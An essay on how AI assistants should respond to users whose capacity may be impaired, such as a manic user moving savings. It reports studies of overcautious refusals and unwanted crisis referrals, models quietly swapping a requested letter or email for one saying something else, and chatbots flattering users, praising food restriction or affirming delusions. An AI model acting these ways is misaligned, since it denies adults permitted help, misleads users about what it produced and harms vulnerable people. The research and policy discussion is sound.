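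They also saw drawbacks to referrals. One said that giving someone only a crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them", and another said that a hopeless person might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. The clinician who cited "do no harm" thought a referral was the safest default because people could take any reply badly. That doesn't quite follow, because a referral can also do harm, and the interviews give no way to compare the risks.

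The clinicians' own practice is closer to what the users asked for. One discussed a user who had asked a chatbot where to find methamphetamine. She would want to know why the person wanted it, since a landlord might be willing to accept the drug instead of rent. Another said she assesses suicidal thoughts by asking about plans, intent and means, and responds more strongly as the answers become more worrying. Therapists can also repair the relationship after breaking a client's trust to keep the client safe.

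Some professionals worry more about chatbots that agree too readily. The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 psychologists in April 2026, and 97% believed that chatbots could inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours, according to Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026). This is easy to agree with because it is only about what could happen. Eating disorder specialists consulted for *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) said more specifically that some patients feel the disorder fits their identity and values, so they avoid treatment and may look for AI support that doesn't challenge them. A chatbot would need to distinguish a patient who stayed at home because she was sad from one who did so to punish herself for eating.

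Ajmani and Nguyen (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, and interviewed experts. The experts considered human contact essential. The users had often turned to AI because they couldn't reach a professional or were afraid of burdening someone. Advising them to talk to a person is sound, but it doesn't address either problem.

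### Answers that users cannot explain

*The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) draws on several earlier interview studies of people who used chatbots for mental health support, often in moments of intense distress. Many had little idea how the chatbot produced its answers. One called ChatGPT's advice "pure science" and believed it was telling them the correct thing to do. In one study, all the participants had started using chatbots for other purposes, several of them for programming, so they never had the conversation in which a therapist explains what therapy can offer and when confidentiality ends.

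Pendse and colleagues cite research suggesting that acute distress makes people more likely to accept new information as fact and act on it, especially when it seems to come from an authority. Someone in that state might follow bad advice, but might also abandon a good plan because a chatbot treated it as dangerous. If Ruth's assistant refused to help in September without explaining why, she wouldn't know whether the refusal reflected doubts about the venture, doubts about her, or a rule about bank transfers.

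Giving reasons would help, but Pendse and colleagues warn that a longer explanation could make an answer look more authoritative without making it easier to understand. They want chatbots to explain their limits early and encourage people to reflect on an answer instead of treating it as an instruction. They also propose a form of advance directive for chatbot users. They based their argument on other people's interviews and did not test whether these proposals work.

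### Cognitive impairment and silence

In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment. Doctors had classed the impairment as mild in 22, moderate in 12 and severe in 11. The researchers interviewed 31 of the participants, and doctors or relatives described how the other 14 used AI. The participants used conversational health apps, memory exercises and companion chatbots, many with built-in restrictions.

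A man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, but the app required a second person's face to allow the change. Another man objected to having to consult his family about things he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." The same man trusted an app more after it declined to tell him what was causing his dizziness and admitted that it didn't know.

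Caregivers prioritized controlling risk. A doctor said involving people made everyone feel more secure, because doctors, at least, are accountable. Another was glad when an app indicated uncertainty, since that kept wrong information from reaching patients.

This disagreement almost disappeared among the most severely impaired people. One caregiver said that the woman in their care did whatever she was told and showed no sign of finding it troublesome. The restrictions may have suited her, but Meng and colleagues give several other explanations. People with severe impairment may no longer recognise a restriction or be able to object to it. They also use the apps less, and caregivers often choose the options and press the buttons for them.

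Some people may really change their minds. A man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry but was now "just right for me". He could explain this himself, but the researchers interviewed none of the 11 people with severe impairment, so the disagreement could have continued among them without appearing in the interviews. Meng and colleagues sensibly asked caregivers to report only what they could observe, but someone who has just chosen an option for a patient is poorly placed to judge whether the patient wanted it.

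Silence is weak evidence of agreement, especially when the system itself has reduced a person's role in decisions. Meng and colleagues point out that caregivers may rate a design more highly the more it reduces that role. They recommend asking people what they want while their impairment is still mild.

These findings apply only partly to psychiatric illness. Dementia usually gets worse, so the person may never recover enough to be asked again, whereas Ruth can look back on September once she is well. Many psychiatric patients also object loudly and complain that nobody believes them. But a severely depressed man who answers "whatever you think" to every question may be as hard to interpret as the woman who did whatever she was told.

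### What people with a diagnosis say they want

In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About 95% had received a psychiatric diagnosis at some point, and half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Participants rated the importance of seven qualities from 1 to 5. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations scored highest at 4.46, respectful pushback scored 4.21, and emotional warmth scored lowest at a still high 3.99.

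People say they want honesty, but their thumbs-up clicks can reward flattery. They may not recognise flattery when it is about them, or they may enjoy it at the time but disapprove of it in general. A developer that counts only clicks will miss the preference for honesty that people state clearly when asked.

The participants also ranked six possible replies to a message from someone thinking about suicide. The favourite was to acknowledge the person and then show crisis resources. They were divided over connecting the person to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

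Varadarajan and colleagues turned these rankings into a score from −3 to +3, where a positive score means someone would rather get crisis resources or a handover than continue the conversation. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk. The highest-risk group was almost evenly balanced on average, so the result doesn't show that they opposed outside help.

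Some participants had practical reasons for caution, although a clinician might see their weaker enthusiasm as part of the illness. One in five had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One said that nobody could look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, if they went into hospital. The survey doesn't show whether such fears explain the lower scores, and how people rank imaginary replies may not predict what they would want in a crisis.

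These users also had reason to want more protection against harm from the chatbot. Two thirds of those with active suicidal thoughts said that AI had normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief, compared with 44% of those without such thoughts. Participants whose chatbots suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional. Neither of these last two findings establishes causation.

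The main results compare people by suicide risk, so they don't show what people with bipolar disorder or psychosis want. Purohit and Heuer (2026) excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder from their interviews for *A Conditional Companion* because losing touch with reality might affect "the reliability and comparability of the results". They interviewed 20 people in the UK with conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. The participants set themselves sensible limits, using chatbots for everyday worries but considering them inadequate for crises and trauma.

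Comparability is a fair concern in a study of 20 people, but the researchers could have dealt with reliability by asking about current symptoms instead of excluding everyone with these diagnoses.

Surveys of what these groups want from an assistant are hard to find. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) covers how often and why people at risk of psychosis use AI, rather than what they want from it. In *Improving the Utility, Safety, and Ethical Use of a Passive Mood-Tracking App*, 17 people with bipolar disorder discussed a mood-tracking app and saw both advantages and drawbacks in sharing its data with relatives and clinicians. An assistant that alerted someone when Ruth stopped sleeping would raise a similar issue, but the researchers did not ask participants about such an assistant.

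### People who might want to be stopped

Many people with bipolar disorder support self-binding directives, so some would probably want an assistant to hold them back during an episode. The most relevant interviews are with people who regret what they did with a chatbot's encouragement. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said that intense chatbot use had detached them from reality. Some had publicised their AI-assisted work or pursued patents, and some had lost sleep or money. The team's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), reports that participants had rejected concerns from relatives and others around them, and that one later said, "I was just wrong."

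This is a good reason not to treat a user's confidence as proof that all is well. But the researchers found these people in an online community for those who had been through such "spirals". Anyone who still believed the chatbot, or whose odd-looking project had succeeded, would have had little reason to join.

Relatives can report on people who don't think anything is wrong. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm and found loss of insight in 40.5% of them. Relatives, partners, friends and others provided 90 of the accounts. Such reports can also be wrong. J.N.'s partner called her accusations delusional, but he was unfaithful.

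Users can also say in advance what should count as a warning. *Private Yet Social* (2024) describes how people with eating disorders wrote plans listing their own warning signs, then used a chatbot called WellnessBot for ten days. One participant had listed stopping at the grocery store on the way home. After bingeing and purging, this participant went for a walk and told the chatbot, which advised against going to the store, in line with the participant's own plan. The participant avoided the store and went home.

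It didn't always use the plans so well. Two people had wanted help with an eating disorder, and it too readily treated their bad moods as symptoms. When one said they felt tired, it reminded them that they tended to binge when tired. When the other was upset because their mother had objected to a charitable donation, it asked about purging.

### Harm that nobody mentioned

The WellnessBot researchers also read the chat logs and found harmful replies. The chatbot praised users for restricting their food and told one that everything they had eaten that morning was nutritious "except for the cookie". Yet no participant reported harm in the interviews, and 22 wanted to keep using a chatbot for their recovery. The researchers attribute this partly to trust in AI. The interviews alone would have made WellnessBot seem much safer than it was.

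Logs can mislead in the opposite direction. A rater who saw only the chatbot's reply to the man who mentioned his drink would probably have marked "You should speak to a doctor" as polite and responsible. Only the interview showed that he felt infantilised and watched. To start estimating how common these complaints are, a developer could add them to its rating form and have former patients look for them in a random sample of conversations.

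## How an assistant should treat a user whose capacity is in doubt

AI companies and legislators have written rules about users at risk, but none of these rules cover what an assistant should do when a user may be unable to make the decision they face.

### What the written rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by who gives them, with OpenAI's first, then those of the business that built the app, then the user's. If two instructions from the same user conflict, the later one normally takes priority. So if Ruth asked in March to be held back during an episode and withdrew the request in September, the assistant would normally follow the withdrawal. This edition, published in October, also added guidance on responding safely to signs of delusion or mania and on not affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked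 to distress.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 reorganisation of the document around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that bears most directly on Ruth. The model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the model should warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it. That is a good rule for people who can use a warning, but the passage doesn't cover those who can't. Mowshowitz also complains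 that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases.

In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues also want Claude generally to favour autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the user. They let users turn off suggestions of professional help if there are no signs of risk. By these rules, an assistant should grant Ruth's request in March, but they leave open whether two hours of sleep counts as a sign of risk when the question is about savings.

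Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The ban applies, regardless of intent, if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that had learned to win approval from manic users by encouraging their investments might well break the law. But EU law defines disability as a long-term impairment, so a first manic episode might not qualify, and the Article doesn't specify when doing what a vulnerable person asks becomes exploitation.

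California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is narrower and more definite. It covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Their operators must publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. The law makes no exception for users who have asked not to see the referral. It does not cover mania, money or decision-making capacity.

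These rules leave developers free to choose among at least five deference policies.

### Treating everyone alike

An assistant could ignore what it knows about a person's health or state of mind and respond to each request as it would to the same request from any adult. Nobody would be worse off for disclosing a diagnosis, and the assistant would never have to guess who was impaired. The policy also fits the view that disability should not reduce anyone's legal capacity. OpenAI similarly cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as a reason for having models follow a fixed order of instructions even when some people might dislike the result.

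An answer that suits most people can harm someone who is ill. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, imagine a man with paranoid schizophrenia who writes that the cartel is after him and asks what to do. Most people who wrote this would mean it literally, so a model would suggest calling the police or going into hiding. That advice could deepen his delusion, and he might still be happy with it.

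A defender of equal treatment can reply that the assistant could ask everyone who writes this what has happened and whether they are in danger now. Answering would take a witness in a drugs trial only a few seconds. Giving everyone the careful answer works when it is nearly as good for people who don't need it, but works badly when it is a refusal. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that restricting sensitive conversations for everybody takes away support that some people can't get elsewhere and pushes them towards less regulated systems.

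### More caution after any diagnosis

The assistant could instead become more careful in every conversation once it knows of a psychiatric diagnosis. A diagnosis can give early warning. Someone who is becoming manic may not notice it, and a note made in March might help the assistant recognise the episode in September before Ruth does. Xu and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning for children, because some risks to children never show up in any single conversation.

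Applied to adults, the policy treats Ruth as a risk all summer and misses her neighbour, who has never seen a psychiatrist. It also works worse the more troubles a person has. Xu and colleagues describe a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If each of these facts has its own protective rule and the strictest rule applies, this person loses more freedom with every new misfortune.

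Supporters could limit the extra caution to decisions that the diagnosis bears on, such as large investments for people with bipolar disorder. That would be a great improvement, but Ruth may want to invest in March, when she is well. Unless the assistant also considers how she is that day, it will be wrong most of the time. If it does consider this, it is using the diagnosis only to help interpret what it observes, which is a different and better policy.

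### More caution on signs in the conversation

Under this policy the assistant responds to what the user has written, such as a mention of two hours of sleep and a transfer of savings to strangers. OpenAI already does something similar for suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It trains ChatGPT to connect earlier signs of distress with a later request that would look harmless on its own, so that ChatGPT can refuse, calm things down or guide the person towards support.

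Xu and colleagues develop the idea into a general framework. They think that vulnerability belongs to a situation rather than to a type of person, and they distinguish threats to someone's body, emotions, beliefs, decisions and relationships. An assistant doesn't need to establish that a man is psychotic in order to see that it shouldn't agree that his neighbours are persecuting him. Their framework has four safeguards:

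- The assistant infers only what it needs for the reply.
- Its assessment lapses when the situation ends, and leaves no lasting label.
- The user can dispute the assessment, and the objection can change what happens next.
- The response is proportionate to the danger and, where possible, reversible.

For Ruth, this would mean caution about her savings in September and none left over in October.

A weakness of this approach is that an assistant looking for signs of impaired capacity can usually find some. Xu and colleagues add to this danger when they warn that stating a decision firmly isn't evidence that the decision is the user's own. They are right about the people they have in mind, those under a partner's control. But if neither insisting nor agreeing counts as evidence, a user cannot show that she means what she says. The right to dispute an assessment is therefore the most important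 safeguard, and it has to include being told which sign caused the concern and what sort of answer would remove it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework requires more than current systems can reliably do.

### How often a detector would be wrong

Anthropic's researchers found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. Suppose that one user in 300 can't weigh the decision they face, and that a detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 30,000 users, 100 can't weigh their decision. The detector flags 90 of them, along with 299 of the other 29,900. Only 90 of the 389 flagged users, or about 23%, are therefore unable to weigh their decision.

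A larger share of flags is wrong when the state is rarer. If the detector looked only for psychosis or mania and 0.07% of users had either, as OpenAI's estimate suggests, about 6 in 100 flagged users would be ill. Even if one in 300 users were ill, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.3% for half the flags to be right.

Better software would help, but some of the information a chatbot needs isn't in the text. Garcia and colleagues point out that psychiatrists rely heavily on nonverbal cues, and that a chatbot can't find out whether there really is a cartel. Identifying the delusion also wouldn't settle how to respond to it. Depending on the patient, a psychiatrist might acknowledge how much the belief matters to them, gently test it, or steer the conversation elsewhere.

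Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on what happens to the 299 people who are flagged by mistake. If the assistant asks them a question, they lose a few seconds and may be mildly annoyed. If it refuses to help, it denies 299 competent adults something they were entitled to, to obstruct 90 people who may find the same information elsewhere. If it contacts a relative or the police, it tells them that someone may be ill, and does so wrongly 299 times. That disclosure can't be undone, and it could be disastrous for a parent in a custody dispute. So a flag alone can justify a question, a plain account of the risks or a suggestion to wait, but not a refusal or an alert.

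Asking the user a question also provides a second test. If 80% of the impaired users and 10% of the others answer in a way that ignores the risk entirely, that leaves 72 impaired users and about 30 others, so the concern is now justified in about 7 cases out of 10. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the question picks up something the detector missed.

At that rate, a short, openly explained delay becomes defensible when a step is irreversible. Alerting a stranger's family is still not defensible, because it would expose about 30 people who had nothing wrong with them.

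Nobody has measured these rates for decisions like Ruth's. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026), which announced a new test of mental health conversations, noted that most earlier tests had focused on emergencies.

### Following instructions the user gave while well

Ruth could write a rule in March for her assistant to apply in September. The assistant would then follow her judgement instead of a developer's. Most people with bipolar disorder in the British survey liked the idea of a self-binding directive.

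The assistant risks following instructions the user never gave. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models spend ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove an employee. The executive then asked for a letter that went against the view they had built up together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 delivered a usable letter in only 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in all 45. Without the earlier discussion, the five models that Yang could still test always wrote the letter, so the discussion made some of them resist.

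In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation not to take a company public and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies included an email announcing that decision, while 45 included no email and 36 included one that announced something else, such as a pause.

Yang then tested how such a switch affects people. All 360 participants in the experiment asked for a letter cancelling an investment, but one group received a letter that only suspended it. Three quarters of that group sent the letter, including 11 people who said at the end that they still wanted to cancel. An open refusal would at least have shown them that the assistant disagreed.

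For Yang, an assistant may put a user's underlying preferences ahead of a current request only if the user has authorised it to. One programmer, who wanted to learn, told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for it, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. An assistant that guessed from old chats that Ruth is "really" cautious with money would have no such authorisation.

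A manic user can still cancel the rule. Under the order of priority OpenAI gives instructions, the cancellation would normally count, which makes the rule useless when she needs it. A workable model comes from gambling in Britain, where people can bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and can't lift the ban early. A developer could offer a much milder setting, in which a cancellation takes effect only after 48 hours. Ruth might write, "If I mention sleeping under four hours and want to move more than £1,000, show me this note and don't help until two days have passed." Since she chose the delay, the assistant doesn't have to decide whether she is ill.

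### Predicting what the user would want

Most people will never write such a rule. When a hospital patient can't decide, doctors usually ask relatives. A review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) found that relatives and other stand-ins correctly predicted a patient's choice only 68% of the time. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's choice from what similar people want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personal version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and past decisions. An assistant that has talked to Ruth for a year already has much of the material needed to build such a model.

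The case for these tools is good when a patient is in a coma, because somebody has to guess what she would want and a better guess is useful. They are less suitable in psychiatry. The patient is usually awake and saying what she wants, so the prediction competes with what she says. Her past choices may come from both well and ill periods, and someone has to decide which ones count. Her records may show that she "accepted" a drug when the alternative was detention. A predictor that relies on similar patients could also assume, because of her diagnosis, that she wants what other people with bipolar disorder want.

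Checking the prediction is hard too. If doctors follow it and Ruth later approves, her approval may owe something to the treatment.

The assistant can still use a prediction by turning it into a question. It might remind her that in June she turned down her brother's scheme because she wanted six months' rent in reserve, and ask what has changed. She may have a good answer. This follows the rule Mowshowitz quotes, because she still makes the decision.

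### Supporting the user's own decision

Under the last policy, the assistant slows down, asks what the user hopes for and explains the risks in a form she can use. It doesn't have to know whether she is impaired. If she is, she may notice something she had missed, and if she isn't, she loses very little.

Models have not been especially good at asking for missing information or leaving major life decisions to the user. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on simulated requests and used another AI model to judge the replies. The average score was 24% for asking for missing information, although the newest models at the time scored between 62% and 81%. The average was 39% for leaving major life decisions to the user, where the typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

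Another of their results matters more for capacity. They invented users who had to choose between a very odd value, such as a love of palindromes, and a conventional one, such as money. Anthropic's models supported users best overall but did worst here, scoring 25%, because they tended to steer people towards the conventional choice. An assistant can ask Ruth excellent questions and still use them to push her towards a sensible pension.

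Critics of the policy can say that warnings achieve little, because a manic user will agree with every one and carry on. *Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) shows how easily a model can give a warning and then help anyway. In Lee's scripts, a woman or man of thirty says that the day felt like dying and that people treat them as past their prime, then asks which luxury item would impress people, where to meet someone famous, or how to lose weight, perhaps with appetite suppressants and surgery. In 300 sessions, Claude 4.6 never gave the practical help requested. GPT 5.4 gave it in 91% and Grok 4.1 in 99%, nearly always after explaining that it wouldn't solve the real problem. In one form of this, which Lee calls adaptive capitulation, the model agrees that the world is unfair and then uses the unfairness as a reason to help.

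Lee proposes that the assistant add one light remark suggesting another way to see the problem, without arguing against the user's goal. Nobody has yet tested whether such a remark changes what people do. The 900 sessions repeat only three short conversations, so they show how consistent the models were in those conversations, not how the models treat distressed people in general.

The two helpful models weren't obviously wrong, either. Someone can have a horrible day and also want a nice bag, and nothing in the script suggests that this person couldn't weigh the cost. Warning them and then helping respects their choice. Claude's approach seems overprotective for a handbag. The critics are right that asking a question is pointless if the assistant will do the same thing whatever the answer. To support a decision, it has to be ready to help after a reassuring answer and to hold off after a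 worrying one.

### Ruth's case under each policy

| Policy | Conversation | Money | Danger to life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone alike | Leaves out the crisis-line number, as she asked | Gives the usual warning, then the transfer steps | Offers the same emergency help to anyone |
| More caution after a diagnosis | Restores the number all year | Resists, even when she is well | Reacts early, with many false alarms |
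| More caution on signs | Asks about her sleep | Asks about the risk and may delay | Responds to what she has written |
| Follow earlier instructions | Leaves out the number | Has no rule to follow | Gives the number, since she excluded it only from ordinary answers |
| Support her decision | Lets her talk and asks questions | Helps her test the venture | Too slow if this is all it does |

No policy is best in all three columns, so it is sensible to combine them. The assistant should start by supporting her decision, become more cautious if her answers are worrying, and give priority to any instruction she wrote for this situation.

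The assistant should let Ruth talk about the venture for as long as she wants, without flattering her or repeatedly changing the subject. Since it knows about her diagnosis, it can ask once whether this feels like the start of an episode. If she says no, it shouldn't ask again in every reply. It also shouldn't give her a crisis-line number, because crisis lines aren't meant for people at risk of making a bad investment.

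The money needs more care, so the assistant should explain the risk and ask, as a capacity assessor might, how she would pay her rent if the venture failed. If she has a workable plan, it should tell her how to make the transfer, and perhaps offer to check the company's registration or suggest sending a smaller sum first. If she can only insist that the venture won't fail, the assistant should say openly that it won't help with the transfer tonight, explain why, and offer to return to it after she has slept. It should do the same for her neighbour if he gives that answer. It must never give her altered instructions and let her think they are what she asked for.

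By this standard, the assistant in September was right to be cautious but wrong to withhold the steps without first asking anything that could have shown whether she understood the risks.

Withholding the steps does little to protect Ruth, because she can find them in her banking app. For the same reason, it does limited harm if the assistant has misjudged her. An assistant that can make payments itself has more control over whether the money moves, and the best safeguard in that case is a delay of the kind a bank could apply to all its customers. If Ruth still wants to invest after two weeks of normal sleep, the assistant should help her.

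When a user's life may be in danger, the assistant should address her safety before following her earlier preferences. If Ruth writes at five in the morning that she wants to die, it should ask whether she is safe now and give her the crisis-line number, even if she said in March that she didn't want it. It should refuse to describe suicide methods to anyone, so it doesn't need to assess her capacity before refusing.

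How an assistant refuses also matters. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to acknowledge the person, offer one calming or practical step, name a suitable service and end on a hopeful note tied to something the person had written. An AI judge's average score for the refusals rose from 72 to 92 out of 100. The team also tried training the model on examples instead, all built from 14 handwritten responses. That model nearly always refused and referred people to help, but its replies were less relevant to what they had written. The result is a fair warning against training a model to repeat stock replies, though nobody has tried either version with people in a crisis.

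Wherever possible, the assistant should follow what Ruth has agreed to when deciding whether to alert someone. She could name her sister in March and say when to contact her. Without that agreement, the assistant should encourage Ruth to call someone herself. Contacting anyone over her objection should require a clear statement of immediate danger and a decision by a trained person, not just a flag from a detector.

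### What should happen to her thumbs-down

The developer should keep Ruth's thumbs-down and ask her what was wrong, rather than remove the rating because a detector flagged the conversation. At the error rate above, a filter that removed flagged ratings would throw out 389 people's ratings to exclude 90.

If she doesn't reply, her click should get the same weight as any other unexplained click. That weight should be small for everyone, including when the click is a thumbs-up.

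If the user says the assistant got a fact wrong, someone should check it. If she says it should have given her the transfer steps, the developer can ask reviewers to compare its answer with one that first asked about her rent. The reviewers should see what she wrote that night but not her diagnosis, and some of them should be people who have had manic episodes. They might well agree that the answer deserved a thumbs-down because it withheld help before asking a question. The model should then learn to ask first, rather than to hand over the steps.

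The developer could also invite a random sample of all users to reread old conversations a month later and rate them again. Ruth might write in October that she is glad the assistant stalled, or that she missed a good investment and is still annoyed. The developer would learn more from either comment than from her original click. It should keep both ratings with their dates, since the October rating doesn't prove she had no reason to be angry in September.
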